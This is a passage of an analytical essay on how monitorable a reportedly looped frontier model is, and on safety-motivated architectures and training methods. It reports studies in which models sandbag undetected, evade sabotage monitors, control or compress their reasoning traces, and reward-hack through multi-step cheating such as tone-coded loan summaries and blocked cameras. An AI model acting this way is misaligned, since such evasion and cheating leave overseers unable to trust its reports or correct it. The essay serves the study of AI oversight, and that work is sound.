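A fairer comparison gives the looped and ordinary models the same computation per token, the same number of weights and a similar cache. *SMELT*, a September 2026 study that Raschka reviews, did this by running the middle half of the layers twice, narrowing the network to offset the extra computation, and adding weights elsewhere to replace those lost. It tested models of up to 54 billion weights and estimated that the looped ones needed 6.8% to 18% less training compute to predict text as well as the ordinary ones. On a training run that cost $1 billion, that would save $68 million to $180 million. OpenAI has not said how much it saved on Astra.

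Raschka cites a 2025 study in which looping barely changed how much a model could memorise but improved its performance on multi-step maths problems. These are also the problems on which a model without looping would most need to write out its working.

Another commercial advantage Kahn mentions is that rivals find it harder to copy a model whose reasoning is partly unwritten. This is probably a minor advantage for OpenAI, because it has hidden its raw reasoning traces from customers since 2024.

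### The reports and OpenAI's replies

Shopifreaks, a news digest, summarised The Information's story the same day in *OpenAI’s upcoming Astra model uses a looping technique...* (2026). According to the digest, OpenAI had limited its use of the technique to keep Astra's trace legible. Researchers inside and outside the company worried that rivals would not limit it in the same way. OpenAI also announced that day that it would release Astra with additional monitoring.

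Pachocki replied within hours, saying he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He said the depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He added that monitoring reasoning traces was fragile and getting harder, for reasons that did not depend on architecture, and that he would write about those reasons soon.

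OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. That day Kahn reported that Pachocki had promised to share more details of Astra's architecture. Three days later Pachocki published his reasons for thinking that monitoring was getting harder, but did not describe Astra's design. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which runs to 29 September, lists no additions about architecture either.

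| Claim about Astra | Basis |
|---|---|
| It uses recurrent depth | The Information's report, which cited a person with knowledge of the model's development |
| OpenAI capped the technique to keep traces legible | The Information's report; Kahn attributes a similar statement to Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's public statement |
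| It runs three or four loops | A guess in the LessWrong post |
| Its reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's | OpenAI's system card |

Raschka thinks Astra is very likely looped, but stresses that OpenAI has not officially confirmed it. Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with up to twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4.

The statement is also consistent with a wide range of loop counts. If GPT-4 had 120 layers, for instance, Astra could have up to 240 and stay within a factor of two. A model with 20 input layers, a 20-layer block that runs ten times, and 20 output layers would reach 240. OpenAI hasn't published the number of layers for either model, so outsiders can't check the real figures.

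### How monitorable Astra is

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, lists seven important facts about the release's safety. One is that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported this in the same list as its preferred account of Astra as a better aligned model, rather than somewhere less prominent.

The system card describes two kinds of test. In the first, OpenAI gave the model tasks from the evaluation suite it introduced in December 2025, without trying to make the model evade monitoring. Monitors that read the trace, either alone or with the actions, did worse on Astra than on Sol for most trace lengths. A monitor that saw only the actions did better on Astra, although OpenAI attributes part of that improvement to flaws in the tests. In one test, Astra scored better because it was worse at hiding a violation.

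The fall occurs mainly because Astra's traces are shorter than Sol's and more often empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closes when both models write longer traces of similar length, but it remains in a test of destructive actions and in another where a patient's opinion influences the answer to a health question. In those cases, Astra's traces give reasons that make its answers look independent of the influence.

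OpenAI also measures how well a model can control its trace, because a model that can follow instructions about how to write its reasoning might also be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported results for 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined an ordinary test question with an instruction about the trace, such as writing it in lowercase or avoiding certain words. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it.

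Larger models had somewhat more control in that study, but longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced it. In one small open model, control fell more than tenfold during training. The researchers concluded that the ability was unlikely to be a major risk at the time, but said they did not know why it was so low or whether it would stay low. OpenAI committed to reporting the ability in future system cards.

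Six months later, Astra complied 60.9% of the time when its traces were between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. Longer traces are harder to control, so the comparison holds length constant, and its figures do not exactly match the March scores. Astra's control also increased during reinforcement learning, the opposite of what OpenAI had found in March.

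Before the release, the UK AI Security Institute ran its own tests of how hard a maths problem each model could solve without writing any reasoning, measuring difficulty by the time the problem would take a person. Astra's success rate was 50% on problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes, while Sol's was 50% on problems that would take 3.6 minutes. The institute cautions that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its figure. It also found Astra's reasoning trace generally understandable, though more compressed than Sol's and with more unclear phrases.

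In the second kind of test, OpenAI instructed the models to do something wrong and, in many cases, to conceal it. Astra was much better than Sol at this. It could sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test, without a monitor detecting it. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. In simulated sabotage tasks, Astra sometimes avoided triggering the most urgent alert in OpenAI's own monitoring system. A more sensitive monitor designed for the test, with access to both the trace and the actions, detected nearly every attempt.

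Astra did not seem able to disguise long reasoning. When researchers gave it a secret maths problem that it could solve only by writing out its working, the monitor with full access always detected the work. OpenAI infers that the danger may be mostly limited to harmful tasks that the model can do without much written reasoning. But a trace can help with a harmful task without revealing its purpose, such as by recording innocent-looking facts the model will need later.

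OpenAI says its findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. This is true of the results on evasion, but Astra also scored lower in the ordinary tests, where nobody asked it to hide anything. In a further test, researchers told Astra to carry out an attack. The monitor caught fewer attacks when the researchers mentioned that it would read Astra's trace, even though they did not ask Astra to avoid detection.

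OpenAI released Astra because it judged that the model behaves better than Sol. It had both models redo 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and a monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times. A model that reveals less could receive fewer flags without behaving better, but this probably does not explain the whole difference, since OpenAI finds that highly destructive behaviour is usually visible in a model's actions.

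For later models, OpenAI promises that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", but the system card does not define the limit. The promise allows a larger loss if OpenAI finds another way to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. This exception is reasonable if the substitute works, but without a published limit, outsiders cannot tell when OpenAI would need a substitute.

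### Why monitorability fell

OpenAI attributes the fall to more capable models, not to the architecture. It says in the system card that it is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its trace, and "fairly confident" that significant direct grading does not either. Korbak, who helped investigate the change, blames "a jump in intelligence" for the loss of monitorability. He reports that over a few generations, models' control over the trace has risen along with their ability to complete tasks without one.

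Pachocki gives three reasons why reasoning traces are becoming less reliable, none of which involves architecture. First, models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, which blurs the boundary around the private trace. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, improved pretraining lets them do much more without writing anything down.

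The pattern Korbak describes is also consistent with an effect of looping, because extra depth can make a model better at tasks without written reasoning. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites experiments in which 30% more layers doubled the length of task a model could complete without written reasoning. If the same relationship held for loops, using them to double a model's depth would multiply that length by about six. The UK AI Security Institute measured a roughly 8.6-fold increase from Sol to Astra.

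This calculation shows only that depth could have had a large effect. According to the post, the exact 30% figure deserves little confidence, and a loop probably adds less than a new layer would. Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, so the difference in depth between Astra and Sol is unknown. The post also reports a rough estimate by Joey Yudelson that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its success at evading monitors in SHADE-Arena. If the estimate is right, doubling the depth would have little effect on evasion, even if it made the model much better at doing maths without writing out the steps.

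Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, reacting to the first report, thought that Astra would still depend on written reasoning, but less so, and that this might make its traces much less useful for oversight. He was predicting the effect of a recurrent-depth architecture, since he wrote before OpenAI published its results.

Raschka considers the link unproven. In his first note on the reports, he explains that reusing layers does not suppress the trace, though a model that makes more passes may need fewer written steps. A larger ordinary model can also need fewer steps. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Sol, uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, and Raschka doubts anyone considers Sol much less interpretable because it uses fewer tokens. He thinks Astra may simply make fewer mistakes and need less backtracking.

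Raschka's comparison is less reassuring than he intends, because OpenAI found in December 2025 that a smaller model reasoning at greater length was easier to monitor than an equally capable larger one. Shorter traces can therefore reduce oversight even when they result from greater skill. But this also supports his main point, since a model without loops could lose oversight in the same way.

The nearest published experiment, an August 2026 study that Raschka reviews, is inconclusive. The researchers fed a small model's final internal state into its computation of the next token, which is a different kind of recurrence from the one reported in Astra. The model wrote shorter traces without losing accuracy on a maths test, but the effect disappeared after it was trained to follow instructions. The researchers did not test whether adding ordinary layers would also shorten the traces.

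OpenAI could test the question more directly than any outsider. If Astra can run with fewer loops, the company could vary the number and repeat the monitorability tests on the same weights. Otherwise, it could train two smaller models that differ only in whether they loop. In the system card, OpenAI states its confidence about architecture without giving the measurements behind it. It also says it is still investigating the causes, so its explanation is provisional, although it has the best evidence.

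If OpenAI is right, building Astra without loops would have done little to keep its reasoning readable, because a more capable ordinary model would have had much the same problem. A lab that wanted to avoid the problem would then have to give up more, for example by deploying a smaller model or delaying a more capable one.

### Restraint, a red line or a precedent

OpenAI's researchers present Astra as an example of moderation. Korbak said that the day a leading lab trained a recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable model at full scale would be one of the darkest of the current AI era, and that "this day is not today". His colleague Micah Carroll warned that it would be foolish for rivals to abandon monitoring because they wrongly believed OpenAI had done so. Both wanted labs to agree on limits.

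Steven Adler said OpenAI seemed to have crossed a red line. His charge depended on the report being true, and on a stricter rule than those in the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues or the Forum's advice. OpenAI could have followed both documents and still built Astra. But the paper cited the work of Geiping and colleagues, so its signatories knew about this kind of architecture when they asked developers to be careful.

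Many critics worried more about what might come next. Several experts told Kahn that Astra was not necessarily hard to monitor, but that OpenAI had made the technique look acceptable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low. He warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with precise technical specifications.

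Greenblatt feared that the natural next step was to increase the hidden reasoning until a model did almost all of its thinking that way. He said the development might be the worst for AI safety so far, and hoped OpenAI would stop at its present limit. His concern came partly from his work on the outside investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, where investigators relied heavily on the agents' traces. If the agents had reasoned internally, they could have prepared a false account of what they were doing without leaving signs of the plan in their traces.

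One objection to the precedent argument is that OpenAI did not invent looping, and rivals could have adopted it anyway. Researchers had published the idea eight years earlier, and Nanbeige's developers released a looped model in July 2026. Outsiders had also speculated that Anthropic used loops, as Tech Newsday's *Open-source project proposes loop-based architecture for Anthropic’s Claude Mythos* describes, though their guess is not evidence of how Anthropic built the model. Still, competitors could learn from a successful frontier model that the technique is worth using at the largest scale, which they could not learn from small experiments. The precedent argument is therefore plausible even if Astra's own loops do little harm.

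Looping might also be less opaque than its critics fear. A model trained with a variable number of loops has to be able to produce a sensible token after any of them, so a monitor could convert the state after each loop into a token and record it. A commenter on the LessWrong post who had tried this with an Ouro model reported that more than 95% of tokens stayed the same from loop to loop, so a monitor could concentrate on the few that changed. This was an informal experiment on a small model. The record would also show that a token changed but not why, and a series of single tokens conveys much less than a written explanation.

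### Applying the four conditions

OpenAI made two decisions that could count as choosing a design because it is easier to align. The first was whether to use loops. If The Information's report is correct, OpenAI used them, so it did not give up the more efficient design to keep every step of reasoning as readable as possible. That decision would not be evidence of restraint, but it would not necessarily mean that OpenAI traded safety for efficiency either, since the company believes the architecture had little effect on monitoring.

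The cap on looping is a better candidate. To meet the first condition, OpenAI must have had a real alternative, in this case a version of Astra with more loops that it had good reason to expect would work. Geiping and colleagues showed that a small model could benefit from dozens of loops on some tasks, but larger models have used only a few. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether more loops would have made Astra better, or whether the company tried them.

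There is some evidence for the second condition, that alignability influenced the choice. The Information reported that OpenAI capped the number of loops to keep the trace legible, which fits the company's reliance on traces elsewhere. But Nanbeige's developers also stopped at two loops, and they did so only for cost and performance. OpenAI's engineers could have reached a similar number for the same reasons. An internal record showing that they wanted more loops but didn't add them because of the safety argument would settle the question.

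The third condition, a sacrifice of capability or money, depends on the same missing fact. Capping the loops was a sacrifice only if more of them would have improved Astra rather than wasted computing power. OpenAI did make other sacrifices. It monitors all of Astra's tool use for customers, which it says takes significant computing power, and it has no plans to offer a mode in which Astra answers without reasoning first. Those are restrictions on how people use a finished model, so they do not show that the company chose a weaker architecture.

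On the fourth condition, the cap became public only when The Information reported it on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI's statements that month do not show whether it would keep the cap if a rival succeeded with deeper loops. OpenAI could make a later test easier to judge by publishing Astra's depth and its limit on the loss of monitorability. If it then kept to those figures while a deeper model offered a clear saving, it would have met the condition that the invented company failed.

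## Designs made for oversight, and how far they got

The dispute over GPT-6 Astra was about how much of an efficient design a company should hold back. Researchers at the same companies have also invented networks and training methods that people could understand or supervise more easily. Some of them measured the trade-offs, so these cases show more about what a safer design sacrifices than most of the public record does. A few smaller organisations went further and made developing a safer design their main purpose.

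### Anthropic's search for readable neurons

A transformer's layers contain thousands of neurons, units that each produce one number. A network would be easier to understand if each neuron stood for one thing, but many respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small Anthropic model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them.

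Anthropic first tried to discourage this through the architecture. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the function that a layer applies to its neurons' values x:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to one, with the largest numbers getting most of the total. If a single neuron represents a concept, the values might be (4, 0, 0, 0), and SoLU leaves them almost unchanged. If four neurons share the concept, as in (1, 1, 1, 1), each value falls to ¼. SoLU therefore favors representing an important concept with its own neuron.

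To test the effect, three members of the team, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, looked at passages that strongly activated a neuron and spent a minute or two looking for one rule that explained at least 80% of them. They judged 600 neurons without knowing which came from a SoLU model. In models of up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of neurons with an apparent meaning from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion weights, the share rose only from 33% to 42%.

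A network that used SoLU alone performed like an ordinary one 30–50% smaller. After Elhage and colleagues added a step that rescales the layer's output, the models performed like ordinary ones between 5% smaller and 5% larger, and training slowed by less than 1%. But the rescaling also amplifies weak signals, so a concept that SoLU had suppressed could pass through in a form that was harder to notice. They warned that someone who looked only at the neurons with clear meanings might wrongly believe they understood the whole layer. They later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about their test, since a neuron with a clear meaning when it fires strongly may have several when it fires weakly.

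Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic kept working on architectures with less superposition because they thought such models were worth building for research, even though they expected them to perform much worse. They dropped the approach because neurons could stay ambiguous even without superposition. Their example is a model with a single on-or-off neuron and text with four equally common features, each of which should lead the model to predict a different next word.

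- If the neuron fires for the first feature only, the model is certain a quarter of the time and guesses among three words otherwise. Its average error is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82.
- If the neuron fires for either of the first two, the model always guesses between two words, and its average error is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Training favours ambiguous neurons because they help lower the error. Anthropic turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break down a trained model's internal activity. These do not constrain how the company builds the model.

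There is no public evidence that any Claude model has used SoLU. Anthropic's researchers reported that the architecture did not do what they wanted, so this was not a case of the company rejecting a working safer architecture because of its price. Elhage and colleagues also wrote that asking a company to spend millions of dollars more for an equally good model would be "a tough sell", even if the gain in understanding was dramatic.

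### OpenAI's networks with most connections removed

OpenAI's design was easier to interpret but much less efficient. In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero.

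The researchers then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they deleted as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance, and called what was left a circuit. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The quotation-mark circuit had nine connections. One neuron detected a quotation mark, another recorded which kind it was, and a later layer copied that information to the end of the text.

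In a second circuit, researchers found a flaw before they had seen the model fail, which shows why this kind of understanding would help with oversight. The circuit measured how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the text so far. From this, Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. When they tested the prediction, the model made that mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

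The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. By Jan Leike's measure, that is an alignment tax of at least 9,900%, far above the 10% he thought might already be prohibitive. Graphics chips are poorly suited to networks whose few connections follow no regular pattern, so Gao and colleagues doubted that better engineering would ever close the gap. They considered it infeasible to train a frontier model this way.

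They proposed two more modest uses. OpenAI could build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 and look for the same mechanisms in frontier models. Or it could train a sparse model to imitate a frontier model's internal activity on one narrow subject, such as deception. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) adds that more efficient ways of training for interpretability "might be easier to put in production". Other researchers have since studied the models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

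We cannot tell from this whether OpenAI would accept a weaker product for the sake of safety, because a design that costs at least 100 times as much was never a real alternative for a company that sells its models. The design's inventors did not present it as one.

### DiffusionGemma: a fast design and a later safety study

Google DeepMind designed DiffusionGemma for speed. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, introduced the model in June as an experimental release that produces text up to four times faster on a single graphics chip. It drafts 256 tokens at once and revises the whole block over several steps. Their announcement does not mention transparency. They say the model's output is worse than that of the standard Gemma 4 models, which they recommend for work where quality matters most.

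The model passes internal numbers from one step to the next. At each position in the block, these numbers are a blend of all the words the model is considering, weighted by their probability. This raised the safety question of whether people could still follow the model's reasoning. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) studied that question, and Brendan O'Donoghue, who co-wrote the announcement, was one of the study's advisers. The researchers used a measure of hidden reasoning that their colleagues had published earlier in the year, and the answer depended almost entirely on whether the blends counted as readable.

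| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 of the same size | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the blends are readable | 23,571 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are not | 608,016 |

The last figure is based on 48 steps. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would reduce the depth to about a third of that figure.

The researchers tested whether the blends were readable by removing every candidate word with a probability below 3%. DiffusionGemma did as well as before on tests of coding, maths and science, so it had not been relying on anything hidden in the unlikely words. Even in the first steps, more than 85% of the remaining candidates matched or resembled a word that the model finally wrote at or near that position, so most of the hidden activity was guessing at the text to come.

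A person reading DiffusionGemma's finished answer may not see every step it depended on. In one test, Engels and colleagues asked for a number sequence in which the word "Gold" replaced any final digit 3. The model sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the next numbers, and only then changed it to "Gold". DiffusionGemma still scored about the same as Gemma 4 on OpenAI's monitorability tests. That may be partly because long answers run over many blocks, which the model writes in order.

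The researchers caution that the result may not hold for later models. DiffusionGemma's blends stay close to real words because of specific design choices, and extensive outcome-based training could move them further away. The study is useful safety work and came out in the same month as the model. But it assessed a design that the company had chosen for another reason, and neither document says what Google DeepMind would have done if the blends had proved unreadable.

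### Grading each step at OpenAI

Training methods are easier to adopt than architectures, because a company can apply them to the network it already has. OpenAI's process supervision is an early example. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) wanted a grader that could judge a model's mathematical working as well as its answers. Contractors marked each step in 75,000 solutions as right, wrong or unclear, producing about 800,000 labels, and the researchers trained a version of GPT-4 to predict them.

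The grader scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps are correct. If each of ten steps has a 98% chance of being correct, the solution scores 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. If one of those steps has only a 30% chance, the score drops to about 0.25, and that step's low probability shows where the problem is. A grader trained only on final answers can't locate the problem this way, and it also learns to give high scores to bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

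Lightman and colleagues gave two alignment-related reasons for preferring their method. People find it easier to interpret, and it rewards a model for following reasoning that a person has endorsed. The method also worked better. When a model wrote many solutions to each problem and the step-by-step grader chose one, the chosen solution was correct for 78.2% of a set of competition problems. On more than 200 newer exam questions, the same grader reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a grader trained on answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

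Training a model on individual reasoning steps required people to label them. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates the improvement at about 8% and describes the labour cost as significant. Later theory gave companies less reason to collect these labels. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about the training data, learning from outcomes is not fundamentally much harder than learning from steps. If the advantage of learning from steps came from imperfect algorithms, better algorithms could remove it without any step labels.

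In their 2023 study, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used their grader only to choose between finished solutions, and left training a model against it to later work. By the time OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it had a policy of leaving reasoning traces ungraded, which rules out using such a grader on the trace during reinforcement learning. Bowen Baker, who worked on the 2023 study, was the first author of the 2025 experiments that supported the policy. Grading every step and grading none had both been recommended on alignment grounds, the second to keep the trace honest. There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained a released reasoning model on human labels for each step. If OpenAI dropped the idea, it also avoided a great deal of labelling, so the episode is weak evidence of what it would give up for safety.

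In 2024 OpenAI tried to make models' written solutions easier to check, using a game between two models. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions to maths problems, and a weaker one, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover is rewarded in some rounds for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in others for wrong solutions that fool it. The verifier gets better at spotting misleading solutions, and the prover, when rewarded for correct ones, has to write them so that a less capable reader can follow. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) found a tension between performance and legibility on grade-school maths, and presents the game as one way to manage it. This version needed known correct answers, and the researchers wanted future versions to work without them. As with process supervision, no published account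 shows that OpenAI used the game to train a product.

### Google DeepMind's short-sighted learner

MONA, a Google DeepMind method from January 2025, is the clearest case of researchers designing a training method for oversight and accepting that it would make models less capable. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses cheating that takes several steps, where an early action looks harmless but helps a later one succeed. A supervisor who checks each action may notice nothing wrong.

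Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it credits each action with the rewards that follow from it. At step i, the agent learns to choose the action that maximises:

rᵢ + (expected rewards from all later steps)

MONA leaves out the later rewards and adds a supervisor's judgement of how useful the action seems for the future:

rᵢ + approvalᵢ

The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the supervisor when the agent acts. Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Easy tests and thorough tests both earn a reward of 0.9, but the program then earns 1.0 if the tests are easy and 0.6 if they are thorough. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, giving 1.9 for easy tests and 1.5 for thorough ones, so the agent learns to write easy tests. MONA trains the first step only on its own reward, which is 0.9 either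 way, so the agent gains nothing by writing easy tests.

Farquhar and colleagues built three environments in which an agent could earn more reward by cheating over several steps. The first two used a Gemini model, and the third was a simple grid game.

| Task | What ordinary training taught | What MONA taught |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then a program that passes them | Correct but very easy tests, and poor programs | Better programs, despite a lower score in training |
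| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide | Hinting at nationality through the tone of the summary | Decisions that did not depend on nationality |
| Push one box into a hole in view of a camera | Blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes | Pushing in one box |

The most striking result came from the loan task. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the researchers had made nationality a perfect predictor of the correct decision. The agent trained in the ordinary way learned to avoid almost all penalties by describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, then basing its decision on that tone.

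The researchers found that the cheating came back when they based MONA's approval on what actually happened after an action instead of on a supervisor's forecast. MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as telling users what they want to hear. The experiments were artificial in one respect. The researchers told the coding model that it was a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at the task for training to improve it.

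By design, a MONA agent cannot learn a brilliant plan that its supervisor fails to appreciate, like the move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts in 2016. It will therefore, almost by definition, earn less reward than an ordinary agent. Farquhar and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between novel excellence and evidence that the agent's actions are beneficial. They "do not recommend that today's systems be trained with MONA", because they consider the dangers of current systems limited and think better monitoring should come first.

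That advice is defensible, and it means that management did not overrule Google DeepMind's safety researchers by leaving MONA out of Gemini. But the advice dates from early 2025, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were cheating over many steps in a real setting. Every company that trains such agents can now reasonably ask whether it is time to use MONA. Google DeepMind has not said what would change its position.

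### Inoculation prompting in Claude

Anthropic trains its Claude models with constitutional AI, which it introduced in 2022. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles, then learns from the rewritten answers and from an AI's judgements about which answers fit the principles better. This is ordinary safety training, which neither changes the rest of the model's training nor makes the network easier to inspect.

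Inoculation prompting, from 2025, changes the instructions a model receives during training to limit a side effect of reward hacking. When a model finds a way to cheat on a coding task and training rewards it, the model may also start to deceive and cheat elsewhere. Developers can try to remove every loophole, but they will miss some, so they also tell the model during training that exploiting the loophole is acceptable. Because cheating is then permitted, the model has less reason to generalise from it to other bad behaviour. The developers remove the instruction after training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the effect as moving the triggers for harmful behaviour outside the situations a model normally meets.

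*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested this on two small open models by adding a sentence to their training prompts that pointed out the loophole. Both models exploited the loophole nearly every time during training, but almost stopped cheating once the researchers removed the sentence. Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid had already tried the method in the environments the company uses to train Claude. They reported that changing one line of the prompt reduced broader misalignment by 75–90%, although the model still cheated more than 99% of the time in training.

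The method went from research to a product within months. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic's risk reports describe using it to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Apart from the practice of not grading reasoning traces, this is the best-documented case of a leading company changing how it trains a frontier model to improve alignment.

Inoculation prompting is also a limited safeguard. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites Wong and colleagues, who found that it gave only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. Other studies it reviews raise doubts about why the method works. Riché and Warncke attribute part of the effect to using any fixed prompt in training, regardless of its content. Another study found that a sentence structured like the inoculation prompt can bring the bad behaviour back even when it means the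 opposite. The model has still learned to cheat, and the developers are relying on nothing in ordinary use resembling the training prompt closely enough to trigger that behaviour.

### Organisations that began from a safer design

A new organisation, unlike a large company with an existing product to protect, can choose its design freely. Ought, a non-profit research group, was among the first to do so. Its founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, and his colleague Jungwon Byun argued in April 2022 that developers should build AI systems out of reasoning steps that people can understand and check, rather than train a whole system only for good results. They called this supervising process instead of outcomes. OpenAI's study of step-by-step grading came a year later.

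Ought applied the idea to Elicit, an assistant that helps researchers find and summarise scientific papers through a series of steps. Elicit became an independent company in 2023 with $9 million of investment and raised another $22 million in early 2025. The design therefore reached a product with paying customers. However, Elicit runs these steps on language models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train them partly on outcomes. Customers can check how the steps fit together and which papers an answer came from, but they can't see inside each step any better than in other products built on these models.

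In February 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, a London company founded in 2022, proposed cognitive emulation, a more ambitious plan to build systems that reason as people do and have limits that people can predict. Language models would be components of a larger system, and the designers would keep unexplained computation to a minimum. Leahy and Alfour themselves called the proposal naive. In December 2024 Conjecture published a roadmap for "cognitive software" that kept the central idea and compared the work to ordinary software engineering, where people specify what each part should do. Both documents are plans, and neither presents a system that could compete with the leading models.

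Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 with about $30 million from philanthropic donors. He wants to build Scientist AI, a system with no goals of its own. One part would propose explanations for what it observes, and another would use those explanations to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio and his co-authors suggest using it first as a guard for ordinary AI agents. Before an agent acts, the guard would estimate the probability that the action leads to harm, and block the action if that probability was above a set limit, such as one in 1,000.

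LawZero's design removes a motive for deception, since a system that only predicts has no goal that a false answer could advance. But a predictor used to guard an agent has to foresee consequences at least as well as the agent does, which could make it as expensive as a frontier model. Anyone who repeatedly asks a good predictor which action would achieve a goal, and then carries out the answer, also turns it into an agent. LawZero launched with a research programme but no working model, and its initial funding was small compared with what the leading companies spend on computing.

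Safe Superintelligence has said far less, though it has far more money. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and a co-author of its process-supervision study, founded the company in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They announced that it would have one product, a safe superintelligence, and that its business model would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. The company raised $1 billion that September and another $2 billion in 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. Gross left in mid-2025, and Sutskever became chief executive.

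The founders said they would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, but they did not say what kind of system they would build. In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever said that his technical approach differed from other companies' and declined to explain it, because researchers no longer discuss such ideas openly. He also said he was now less sure about the company's original plan to release nothing until it had reached superintelligence. Outsiders know the company's stated purpose, leaders and funding, but can't tell whether it has chosen a design that is easier to align or one that Sutskever expects to work better.

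None of these four organisations made any of the leading models of 2026. Elicit has shown that a business can sell a more supervised way of using AI, but nobody has yet shown that a company can reach the frontier with a system built for oversight from the start.

### What reached products

Safety-motivated changes were less likely to reach a leading product the more they altered a model's architecture or training. SoLU and sparse networks changed the architecture and were used only in research. Process supervision and MONA changed what training rewards, and neither is known to have been used in its original form to train a released frontier model. Inoculation prompting adds only a line or so to the training prompts, and Anthropic has used it to train Claude.

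This fits the view that companies follow the frontier, but it is weaker support than it looks. If that view is right, we would expect some company to have turned down a safer design that worked, and that it could afford, to save money or keep up with rivals. That did not happen with any of these designs. Anthropic's researchers abandoned readable architectures because the neurons stayed ambiguous, OpenAI's researchers said from the start that their networks could not compete, and Google DeepMind's researchers advised against using their method yet. A company that cared a great deal about alignment might have made the same decisions, though it might also have paid for more attempts. There is no public record of how much any of the three companies spent on these projects.

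Inoculation prompting is the strongest exception, and it does well on two of the four conditions for choosing a design because it is easier to align. Anthropic had a real alternative, since it could have kept training Claude without the extra instruction. It also very probably added the instruction for the sake of alignment, because the method doesn't change the cheating in training, only how the model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic had a commercial motive too, since customers don't want a coding assistant that deceives them, but it was a motive to fix the same problem.

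It fails the third condition. Adding a sentence to a prompt uses almost no resources, and nobody has reported that it makes Claude less capable. The fourth condition, keeping to the choice when the tradeoff gets worse, has therefore not been tested. Harder tests would be adopting a version of the method that worked better but slowed training, or discarding environments with known loopholes even though they improved the model's coding.

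## Why such decisions are rare

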